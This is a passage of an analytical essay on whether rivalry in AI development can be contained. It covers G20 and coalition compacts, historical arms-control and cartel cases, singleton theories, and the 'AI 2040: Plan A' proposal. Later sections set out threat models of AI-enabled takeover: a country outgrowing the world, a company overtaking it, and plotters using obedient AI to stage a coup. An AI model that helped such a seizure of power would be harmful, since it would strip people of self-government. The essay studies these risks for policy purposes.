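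The G20 includes both the United States and China, so a compact among all its members would cover nearly every frontier developer. Members would get common standards and, if they wanted it, help from the AI Security Institute. That help would be useful, since the institute's budget is about eight times that of its American equivalent, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But Burnham is offering it to other countries without saying they must sign the compact. If he reserved it for signatories, more governments might sign, but fewer models might be properly tested for safety in the meantime.

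Outsiders face no announced penalty, and members face no announced limit on how fast they develop AI. Members would therefore gain little by leaving, unless later negotiations imposed real burdens on them. The harder problem is getting the two leading states to join. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says Britain needs both to take part. Trump has dismissed international guardrails, and his administration boycotted the 2025 G20 summit in South Africa (Rogers, *Britain's chairing of the G20 should start with the Commonwealth*, 2026).

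British officials seem to have a smaller group in mind as a first step. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, relaying Politico's reporting, quotes a senior figure who wants something close to a "coalition of the willing". Few people know what form the compact would take, and Burnham will probably begin with private talks instead of presenting a plan in Miami this month.

A coalition of the willing could agree on tests faster than the whole G20. If restraint works only with enough participation, though, the coalition would fall short as long as the United States and China stayed out. It could still make its tests a condition of selling AI in its markets, which would give American and Chinese developers a commercial reason to take them, whatever their governments thought of the agreement.

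### Ending the rivalry or moving it up a level

The best argument that coalitions can end the rivalry is that they reduce the number of parties that have to agree. If the ten states in the pollution model form two blocs of five, each of which decides as one, every state gets 37.5 even if the blocs ignore each other, compared with 9.5 when all ten act alone. If the two blocs then make a deal, every state gets 50, an outcome that ten separate states could never sustain. Neither bloc gains by breaking the deal, because the other would go back to looking after only its own members.

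Each bloc would also have to keep its own members in line. In a bloc of five, the reward for loyalty has to be worth at least 4 to each state. That rises to 31.5 once the two blocs cooperate fully, because a state that defects then benefits from the restraint of nine others. These are demanding thresholds, but a bloc that controls its members' supply of chips can withhold a lot from a defector. Keeping members in line is also easier in AI than in this calculation, since most members of either bloc have no frontier developer to restart.

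A coalition can also reduce rivalry with outsiders. MacAskill's proposed project would share its profits with countries that stopped training frontier models, and it would promise not to use AI against their sovereignty. If those countries believed the promise, they would have less reason to fear defeat. The project might then keep growing until no serious competitor remained outside.

Coalitions might only replace rivalry between states with rivalry between blocs. A state outside the coalition would have to trust the coalition's promise for years while the coalition grew stronger. This is the same commitment problem that two states face, but with bigger parties. A bloc also has more money, chips and engineers than any of its members, so two blocs could race faster than the countries that formed them. In the simple contest described earlier, each of two rivals spends almost three times as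 much as each of ten.

Blocs also change how governments see one another. A country that buys Chinese chips today is a customer, but if the world divides into two groups, it may look like an enemy's ally. MacAskill lists this among the drawbacks of his plan, writing that it is less likely than a project under the United Nations to include China, which could lead to racing or conflict.

The evidence so far points more to separate groups than to hostile blocs. WAICO has no known limits to enforce, the Manchester Compact has no text, and no government has adopted MacAskill's plan. Meanwhile, the United States and China deal with each other directly. Bertoldi and Buti describe a new "concert of nations", in which a few powers settle disputes at summits and bypass common rules. A pact between Washington and Beijing would fit that pattern. In the pollution model, it would be small enough to hold.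 Other countries would also benefit from the extra safety, but they would have no say over the terms.

A larger coalition's chance of ending the rivalry would depend mostly on what it offered the strongest state outside it. Under MacAskill's plan, China could join only by giving up independent frontier training and entering a project in which the United States could outvote all the other members combined. A Chinese government that feared American dominance would have little reason to prefer joining to building a rival bloc.

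## What happened when earlier rivals tried to cooperate?

In 1946, the Soviet Union faced a choice much like the one MacAskill's plan would give China. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put them under international control if other countries first gave up the chance to build their own.

The idea came from a report that an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal finished that March. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) explains that nations would surrender the technology to an international organisation, which would control the raw materials and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the committee wanted to rely on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment. Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations in June, telling the delegates that they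 had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). His version added punishments that no country could veto.

### Who gives up what first

The Baruch Plan failed because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on who should act first. Moscow would have had to admit inspectors and give up its bomb project while the United States kept its weapons until the controls were working. The Soviets wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. According to the forum post *you need to know about the baruch plan*, the two sides haggled until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

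Both objections made sense. If the Soviets had gone first, nobody could have made the Americans keep their promise, and if the Americans had gone first, a secret Soviet project might have produced the only bombs in the world. Smaller steps on each side might have helped. But Stalin already had a bomb project, and spies inside the American one, so he might have refused whatever the order of the steps.

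The 2025 review also cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who apply the lesson to AI and argue that rivals won't see a plan as fair if it locks in one nation's technological lead.

### Fleets

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy had more success limiting battleships. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Americans and the British could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. All five also stopped most new construction of these ships for ten years.

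The treaty had no inspectors, but governments told one another what they were building, and a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreigners could watch. There was some cheating. Italy's *Zara*-class cruisers, for example, exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by more than a tenth. But the competition mostly continued within the rules. The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies built more of them. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, dealt with that problem for the three largest navies.

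The agreement ended because Japan no longer accepted a limit of 60% of the American tonnage. Its naval leaders wanted equality, and in December 1934 the government gave the required two years' notice. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

### Missiles

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened American and Soviet leaders. Within a year they had set up a hotline and, with Britain, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which were harder to detect, because they couldn't agree on inspections.

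Limits on the weapons themselves took another nine years, during which the Soviet Union spent heavily to catch up. Talks began in 1969, and in 1972 the two governments restricted missile defences and froze the number of missile launchers. They relied on satellites that could count silos to check compliance, and promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring. But the freeze didn't limit warheads per missile, so both sides added warheads to their missiles.

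Later treaties let inspectors in. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, experts told missile types apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the START I treaty of 1991 led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years.

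The last treaty in the series, New START, ended on 5 February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and that Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Russia also stopped the required data exchanges, though both governments said they were still keeping to the limits.

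Putin offered to observe the limits for another year, but Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, which refuses to take part. China's arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads to over 600 since 2020. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia still have roughly 4,000 each, and that Russia wants a new treaty to include Britain and France.

For the first time in more than half a century, no treaty limits the two largest nuclear arsenals. On 20 October, the Kremlin was still calling for urgent talks, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026). A month later in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin declared that nobody should ever fight a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin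 release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### Germs

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons, but Baker and colleagues note that it has no formal verification system and was notoriously violated. Soon after signing it, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that secretly worked on weapons. Together with the military's laboratories, it employed tens of thousands of people.

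In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992. Outsiders noticed the deaths but couldn't prove the cause without access to the site. The same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, so even a visitor to a Biopreparat institute might have found an innocent explanation for what they saw.

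The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist at the Soviet agency Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues hadn't believed it. American restraint didn't reassure the Soviets, because they couldn't check it.

The convention is still in force, so a treaty can last without restraining all its members. A right to inspect may not be enough to restrain them either. Baker and colleagues note that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, but no such inspection has ever taken place.

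### Ozone and satellites

Wider cooperation has worked best when members had something to lose by leaving. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and they later agreed to phase most of them out. Members stopped trading in these chemicals with countries outside the agreement and set up a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes.

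The protocol could take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had joined. Its members therefore already made up a large market when the trade ban began, which made staying out expensive. Every UN member state has now joined.

Countries report their own production, but scientists can also measure the chemicals in the air. In 2018, they found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. Most companies also had little to gain by cheating because manufacturers had developed substitutes, whereas frontier AI has no equally useful substitute.

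Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill modelled his AI project, let its members share ownership of a new technology. The United States founded it in 1964 with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States could have built the satellite system alone, but it wanted to win influence in developing countries and avoid a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T.

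The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions also needed another 12.5% from other members, so it couldn't dictate terms. To get its allies to join quickly, the United States promised to renegotiate the agreement later, and it did. From 1973, new rules capped the American share at 40% and took management away from the American company that had run the system.

Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969 and kept a near-monopoly on international communication satellites for over a decade. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables then took business from it, the end of the Cold War made it less useful to the US government, and its members privatised it in 2001. Intelsat shows that a dominant country can share control with its allies, but the Soviet Union stayed outside and started a rival system in 1971.

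### How long do cartels last?

The evidence on companies comes from many more cases. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed studies of price-fixing cartels and found that they lasted about five years on average. Many collapsed within a year, while others lasted decades. The De Beers diamond cartel went 100 years before its first breakdown.

In 19 industries with detailed histories, secret cheating ended fewer than 10% of cartels, although economists have often assumed that such cheating destroys them. New competitors ended just over a third, and failed bargaining about a quarter. Broader statistical studies attribute between 24% and 59% of failures to cheating and disagreement combined, so they don't show how much of this was secret cheating.

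*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. They lasted 8.1 years on average. The vitamin B6 producers ended their cartel after Chinese companies outside it raised their share of the world market from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993. An agreement among American AI developers to limit the pace of development could fail in the same way.

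About a third of the 81 cartels had a plan for compensating members whose sales differed from their agreed share, and these cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse without intervention by the authorities. Retaliation may be more a symptom of trouble than its cause, but the finding fits poorly with theories in which rivals keep a bargain because one violation would end it forever.

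Successful cartels often preferred milder remedies. In the citric acid cartel, a company that sold more than its quota had to buy acid the next year from a member that had sold less. AI developers could use a similar rule. A developer that trained a model with more computing power than agreed could reduce its use by the excess amount the following year, provided that the extra training hadn't already given it a decisive lead.

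Almost 80% of the 81 cartels ended when antitrust authorities intervened, sometimes because a member had confessed in return for leniency. Companies chose which cartels to report. The chemical company Rhône-Poulenc, for example, reported a cartel that no longer raised prices much but kept quiet about a more profitable one. If AI developers made an illegal agreement to slow down, each could leave by confessing once the agreement no longer suited it.

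A pacing agreement might need to last only for the extra year or two of study that Amodei wants, and just over 90% of the convicted cartels in the sample lasted more than two years. But very short cartels often escape prosecution, so the sample makes cartels look more durable than they are. Cartel members also profit from their agreement, whereas participants in a slowdown may lose money.

### What separates success from failure?

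The table gives a rough judgement of each agreement on four conditions that might explain why some worked.

| Agreement | Could others see violations? | Were the main rivals roughly equal? | Was there little to gain by cheating? | Had a fright brought them together? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Only with inspections | No | No | Yes | Never took effect |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Mostly | Only the United States and Britain | Yes | Partly, after the First World War | Lapsed in 1936 |
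| American-Soviet nuclear limits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Began in 1972, none left since 2026 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | Unclear | Unclear | No | In force, but violated on a large scale |
| Montreal Protocol | Mostly | Not important | Mostly | Yes, after the discovery of the ozone hole | Still working |
| Intelsat | Yes | No | Yes | Only fear of an outside rival | Lasted until 2001 |

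Successful cooperation between earlier rivals was most closely associated with violations that were easy to see and cheating that gained little. A shared scare helps start negotiations, but it wasn't enough to get the Baruch Plan adopted. Rough equality in power seems to matter more between military rivals than among allies, who have less to fear from a stronger partner.

None of these conditions guarantees that an agreement will last. Japan openly left the naval treaty because it wanted a larger share, and the United States wouldn't continue the nuclear limits without China. Disagreements over shares and new competitors also break up many cartels, and inspectors can't solve either problem.

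### How does AI compare?

Large data centres are as easy to find as battleships, but satellite images don't show what the chips are computing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* argues that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that nobody has an equivalent for detecting a harmful AI system in advance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Baker, who is more hopeful and thinks that with suitable preparation, AI would be no harder to verify than nuclear weapons were. For now, a limit on the number of chips looks easier to verify, as the naval treaty was, than a limit on what models can do, which looks more like the ban on biological weapons.

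The United States and China have roughly equal AI models, with the best Chinese ones only months behind. But a treaty that froze computing power at today's levels would require China to accept a ratio of about seven to one in America's favor, and Japan eventually refused a naval ratio of five to three. Limiting each training run to the same amount of computing power in both countries would look fairer. The United States could still use its extra chips to run more models and experiments, so China might want more than that.

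A country that cheated on New START by hiding 50 warheads above the limit would have increased its deployed arsenal by about 3%, and its rival could still have destroyed its cities. Hidden AI progress could be worth much more, and if it produced a decisive advantage, AI would resemble the atomic bomb in 1946 more than the missiles of 1972.

By the time Baruch spoke, the destruction of Hiroshima had given everyone a shared fright. BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* suggests that a spectacular new technology and a sense of crisis can turn proposals that normally look naive into official policy. It also warns that future technologies may not cause such visible harm before governments try to control them. The attack on Hugging Face alarmed the American AI industry, but it killed nobody, and Chinese leaders seem less worried.

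The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to create in September resembles the 1963 hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union. But those two countries didn't agree to limit missiles until nine years later, after a costly arms race.

### Limits of the comparison

Six treaties and organisations are too few to show which condition matters most, and anyone who chooses them already knows how they ended. Including other cases could change the pattern. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while other members promise not to acquire any. It has lasted since 1970 despite that inequality, so rough equality may matter less than the naval and missile treaties suggest.

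AI is also a commercial product with millions of users. Governments that limited battleships or missiles were mainly restricting their own armed forces. To limit AI, they would have to restrict companies whose investors and customers want better models, and the same model may both write advertisements and find military targets. The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can restrict a profitable industry, but the manufacturers of ozone-depleting chemicals could sell substitutes.

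AI also changes much faster than these earlier technologies did. The talks that produced the 1972 missile agreements took about two and a half years. At the recent rate, the record for the most capable AI model would change hands about 18 times in that period. Intelsat's founders saved time by signing an interim agreement and promising to renegotiate, and AI negotiators could do the same. But the United States kept its promise when sharing control of satellites posed little danger to the country. A country that expected to dominate its rivals before the second round of talks would have much less reason to attend.

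## Does competition end in the long run?

Several thinkers expect rivalry between separate powers to end eventually, with the whole world under one authority, even though naval treaties lapse and cartels break up. Others think rivalry will continue as long as states exist. Most of these arguments predate today's AI, and rapid AI progress could undermine some arguments on both sides.

### The singleton hypothesis

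*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. A world government, a dictator or a superintelligent machine would qualify. A moral code could also qualify if its followers favoured one another so consistently that everyone else gained by adopting it. People inside a singleton might still compete, as companies and parties do in a democracy, but nobody could challenge the agency at the top.

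Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. People have moved from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations. Better surveillance, lie detection and AI could make global control easier. One party might gain a decisive lead in technology, or people might accept a common authority after a terrible war, just as the world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

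The historical trend is weaker evidence that competition will end than it appears. The United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 193 today, largely because empires broke up. International organisations have also multiplied, but none can overrule a great power.

Whether a singleton would be permanent matters more to the argument. Suppose the world has a 1% chance each year of falling under a singleton. If singletons never collapse, the chance that the world is under one reaches 63% after a century and keeps rising towards certainty. If a singleton instead has a 1% chance each year of collapsing, the world will have one only half the time in the long run. Bostrom claims only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable", if surveillance and other technologies let it stop every internal challenge. Past empires lacked such technologies, so their collapse is weak evidence against his claim.

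### Recognition and mutual gain

The political scientist Alexander Wendt goes further in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003). He argues that people and groups want others to recognise them as equals, and fight when others refuse. As weapons become more destructive, refusing leads to greater harm. States therefore move, with setbacks, towards a shared monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. A world empire would not end this process, he argues, because the people it conquered would keep struggling for recognition.

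Wendt's argument depends on excluded groups always being able to cause too much trouble to be ignored. AI could strengthen the argument by giving small groups terrible weapons. But it could also give a ruler machine police and soldiers that never tire or change sides, and the ruler could then ignore excluded groups for as long as the machines worked.

In *Nonzero* (2000), the journalist Robert Wright gives a more economic account. He argues that as transport, communication and weapons improve, people have more to gain from working together and more to lose from fighting. Societies that build institutions to capture these gains tend to outdo those that don't, so cooperation spreads to larger and larger groups. Wright sees war between groups as one of the pressures that make people cooperate within them.

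His argument holds only if people continue to need one another. A country that depends on foreign workers, factories and customers loses a lot by ruining them. If AI and robots could do all that work at home, the country would lose much less. Countries and companies that gain from cooperation must also agree on how to divide the gains, and disputes over shares have ended naval treaties and cartels that benefited every member.

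### States without a ruler

Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is the classic statement of the opposite view. No authority stands above states, so each has to look after its own security. Even when two states could gain from an agreement, each has to ask which will gain more, because the other might use a larger gain against it. When one state grows too strong, others build up their forces or form alliances to balance it. Waltz expects this pattern to recur whatever kind of government the states have.

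John Mearsheimer is more pessimistic in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He argues that because states can't be sure of each other's intentions, they are safest when they are the strongest, so great powers keep trying to become the strongest. He thinks none can dominate the whole world, mainly because it is so hard to move armies across oceans to conquer another great power. But he makes an exception for a state that achieves clear nuclear superiority.

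AI might end the competition between states. Waltz and Mearsheimer explain well why states compete when there is no authority above them, but that doesn't show that such an authority can never arise. States have failed to stop a rising power before. Qin conquered the last of its six main rivals in 221 BC and ruled all of China, although those rivals had centuries of experience with alliances. Rivalry lasts only if other states notice a dangerous lead and respond before it is too late, and a very fast improvement in AI would leave them little time.

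### Does selection punish restraint?

Another argument for lasting competition is that whoever gives up least for others will grow fastest and eventually make up most of the population. This could apply to companies, states and perhaps AI systems themselves. If a careful majority grows by 9% a year and a reckless 1% grows by 10%, the reckless group will be half of the total after about 500 years, even if nobody changes their mind.

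The economist Robin Hanson applied this reasoning to space in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), which describes colonists who use up resources in a race to spread as fast as possible. In a message to a mailing list, Bostrom (1998) pointed out that such a race is incompatible with a singleton, because the race would be wasteful for the world as a whole.

The calculation assumes that recklessness does not harm the reckless group itself. If the fast-growing group also has a 2% chance each year of destroying itself, its chance of surviving those 500 years is about one in 24,000. Selection favours taking risks mainly when the harm falls on others or comes late. An AI disaster that killed everyone would not select for caution, because no careful survivors would be left.

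The argument also assumes that the careful majority does nothing for 500 years. The majority could tax the reckless group, refuse to trade with it or stop it by force. A singleton, Bostrom's term for a single decision-making body at the highest level, could change which traits evolution favors. A large enough coalition can do this too, so the selection argument is strongest against restraint that nobody enforces.

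### When a small lead becomes a huge one

Whether rivals have time to respond depends on the kind of growth. If two economies both double every 30 years and one starts 10% larger, it will still be 10% larger after a century, because exponential growth at the same rate keeps the ratio between them fixed.

But AI could make growth speed up as it goes. Today an economy can't quickly turn its output into more workers. If it could build AI systems and robots that do everything workers do, more output would buy more labour, which would produce still more output. A simple equation for growth of this kind is

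d*x*/d*t* = *x*²,

where *x* is the size of the economy. An economy twice as large then adds four times as much at each moment, so it also grows at twice the percentage rate. Starting from *x*₀, its size at time *t* is *x*₀/(1 − *x*₀*t*). The table follows a leader that starts at 1.1 and a follower that starts at 1.

| Time | Leader | Follower | Leader's size relative to follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
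| 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2 | 1.2 times |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5 | 1.8 times |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 times |

A lead of 10% grows to a lead of eleven to one, but most of the change happens in the last ninth of this period. Until then, the follower has little reason for alarm. If it waits for clear evidence of danger, it may see that evidence only when it can no longer do much in response.

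The follower never falls further behind in time, though. It reaches 1.1 about 0.09 time units after the start, and 110 about 0.09 time units after the leader does. But the leader can do more and more during that delay.

No real economy can follow the equation for long, because it makes the leader infinitely large shortly after time 0.9. Growth has to slow eventually, and if both economies reach the same limit, the follower gets there 0.09 time units after the leader and the gap closes. So the lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses that delay to disarm the follower, cut it off or take something the follower can't get back.

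### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) uses the same kind of equation to examine whether a country could dominate the world without attacking anyone, and finds several obstacles.

Countries that trade freely with one another can be counted as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the rest of the world traded freely among itself, it would be the larger economy and would outgrow the United States. To outgrow the rest of the world combined, a country would therefore first need to produce more than half of world output. Forethought thinks this is plausible for the United States if it leads in AI, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If a country started with a quarter of world output and its output rose eightfold relative to everyone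 else's, its share would be about 73%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

Physical bottlenecks could prevent AI from speeding up growth. AI can't instantly supply ore, power stations or chip-making machines, and no country makes everything it needs. Forethought considers a case where cutting off trade temporarily reduces every country's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and might accept the loss if it expected to recover within months. But if scarce inputs stopped a larger economy from growing faster in percentage terms, the argument would fail. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

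Forethought sees copying as the most serious obstacle to a leader outgrowing the rest of the world, because copying makes it cheaper to follow than to lead. Even if the leader kept its research secret, followers could buy its chips and robots and take them apart. If the US led, American companies would also compete to sell AI to German factories, which would then build the new robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that would make both countries richer. Forethought concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

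Keeping secrets might become easier as AI replaces human researchers. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the LessWrong version of the essay, argues that leaks would fall sharply once no human knew the important secrets. This is plausible for training methods, but less so for the design of machines that customers can take apart.

The remaining obstacle is intervention by other states, which Forethought deliberately sets aside. China or Russia would be unlikely to accept its share of the world economy falling towards zero, but the table suggests that it might not recognise the danger in time to act.

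A country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would have a far larger economy than any on Earth. If a leader with 90% of world output claimed 90% of the solar system's resources before its rivals caught up, the rivals would still have only a tenth of the resources even if they later matched its technology.

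### An inspector and an enforcer

AI might also help rivals keep their promises. Human inspectors learn secrets they can pass on, but an AI inspector could examine a rival's code, report only whether it broke the rules, and delete everything else. It could also read far more records than people could. Both sides would first have to agree that neither had put hidden instructions in the inspector, which is hard today because researchers can't reliably tell what a model has learned to do.

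Enforcement is harder than inspection. In the earlier example of a preventive war, a rising state couldn't credibly promise to share its gains, because it would later be strong enough to keep them. A machine that automatically transferred the payment or shut down the state's data centres could make that promise credible, but only if it kept working after the state became much stronger and wanted to switch it off. If the machine ran on the stronger state's own computers, it would not reassure anyone for long.

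Automatic enforcement would also make a mistake disastrous. If a system had a 1% chance each year of falsely detecting a violation and destroying data centres in response, the chance of at least one such mistake within ten years would be nearly 10%. Leaders could reduce this risk by requiring human approval, but then each side would be unsure whether the humans would approve enforcement.

### Rule without consent

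The same technology could let a small group rule a country with little help from anyone else. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. AI systems that obeyed only the plotters would have carried out the assault.

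Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in an interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a president can't easily use a nuclear arsenal to become dictator at home, whereas superintelligence would be useful in every kind of political struggle. This gives Americans a reason to want limits on an American project even if they trust it to beat China's.

The possibility of a domestic coup also complicates the economic argument. Forethought doubts that the United States would agree to make itself and its allies poorer in order to dominate other countries. But a group that had seized power could make that choice without asking anyone, so a coup could be the first step towards such domination.

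### Conquest, market victory and agreement

A singleton could arise by force if a large leap in AI gave the first successful project military superiority. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how that project might rapidly automate the economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. A private company is the least likely to achieve this, because its own government could take it over. Force is the most dangerous route, because rivals may attack before the project succeeds and because the winner has no obligations to the people it defeats.

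Market victory would look more peaceful than military victory. If one country produced 99% of the world's output, it could match the rest of the world's entire income by spending 1% of its own on its armed forces. The other countries might remain formally independent, but they would survive only as long as the leading country let them. Nobody would have broken a law, so there might never be an obvious moment to object.

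A company would find this even harder. Forethought imagines one that owns $1 trillion of factories and robots, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world, and has nine months before a rival catches up. If its equipment doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion and overtake the rest of the world. Forethought first expected doubling to take about a year, which would leave the company far short, but now considers faster doubling more plausible.

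A singleton formed by agreement is the most likely to answer to the people under it. Forethought proposes temporary rules for a coalition of democracies like MacAskill's, with a set date for renegotiating them. The rules would fix each country's votes in advance, because a country might otherwise create enough digital citizens to win every ballot. But fixed votes would become less fair as real populations changed.

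One of Forethought's reasons for excluding authoritarian countries from governing such a project is that most of the gain comes from avoiding a single ruler. Going from one person in charge to 100 million represented is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from there to eight billion adds fewer than two. This is a strange way to count people, because most of humanity falls into the last step, and few of them would consider their exclusion negligible.

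Even a fair agreement could go wrong later. Bostrom points out that when one state fails today, its people can leave, its neighbours can overtake it, and better-run countries offer an example. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, so none of these remedies would be available. Governments' consent at the start wouldn't remove these dangers, so the right to change the arrangement matters at least as much as the first vote.

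### Plan A

The most detailed recent proposal for a cooperative path is *AI 2040: Plan A*, from Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project. It presents its recommendation as a story in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on 9 July.

The plan tries to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better and better successors. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor, describes how it would work:

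1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down the existing ones. The planners expect to find 98.5%.
2. They move those chips to licensed data centres that each side can inspect. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.
3. Companies keep training models under a shared limit on capability. Both countries raise it at the same time.
4. In the mid-2030s, they pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts. Vast numbers of these systems then work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend.
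5. Around 2040, if they are very sure that they have solved it, the countries give AI systems the final say over weapons. Elected and other human leaders continue to make ordinary policy.

Companies would also publish their research methods, so that outsiders could check for dangerous practices and rivals could catch up. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country would still regulate its own companies, with no single global regulator. The plan therefore involves cooperation between independent powers until its final step.

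The planners take unequal growth seriously. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years. The countries therefore limit growth to one doubling a year, which is still very fast by ordinary standards, and confine the most advanced factories to zones that their rivals can inspect.

So that each side could punish cheating, both would build their new data centres where the other could destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would also need regular permission from the rival country to keep running. If the deal broke down, both sides would lose the computing power they had added since signing it.

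Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* doubts that this threat would work. Under the plan, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The planners estimate that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 could therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. If inspectors needed several days to discover a breach, they might be too late.

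A government might also refuse to carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy American data centres, but it would lose its own, along with many of the factories and robots that its economy had come to depend on. China would act only if its leaders feared an uncontrolled intelligence explosion more than those losses. They don't seem to have that fear today, and even if it led them to sign the deal, their successors might not share it.

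Forethought suggests pausing the growth of computing power instead and letting software improve slowly. The two countries could add chips later if that proved safer, whereas few governments would agree to destroy chips they already had. But better software is easier for a hidden project to steal. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer and remains sympathetic to the overall plan.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan has a more basic problem. It appeals to China because it would provide American research and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved America's lead as containment. Both objections are about who gains more, which is Waltz's question, and better verification doesn't answer it.

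Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the first step. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China to match the rules, partly because he expects an American slowdown to slow Chinese developers too.

Critics in the LessWrong discussion *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* worry that the two governments could adopt Plan A and then use its controls for authoritarian ends. A defender of the plan replies that it would spread frontier AI among more companies and countries and let the public see how they train it. This openness would help prevent a secret takeover, but it would do less to stop two governments that openly agreed to keep power for themselves.

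The planners put the chance that governments will adopt something like Plan A at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo thinks that even if adopted, it would carry about a 15% risk of catastrophe. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who doubts that the plan would work as written. He expects people and AI systems working together on alignment to reach wrong answers, but hopes the attempt would produce enough evidence to persuade leaders to shut development down.

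The plan allows the pause to continue until alignment is solved. But it also predicts that a long pause will become unstable, because treaties lapse, chips and software improve, and a hidden project using the missing 1.5% of chips could reach an intelligence explosion after somewhat more than a decade. If alignment takes 30 years, the two governments will have to keep renewing a deal that, by the plan's own forecast, is unlikely to last that long.
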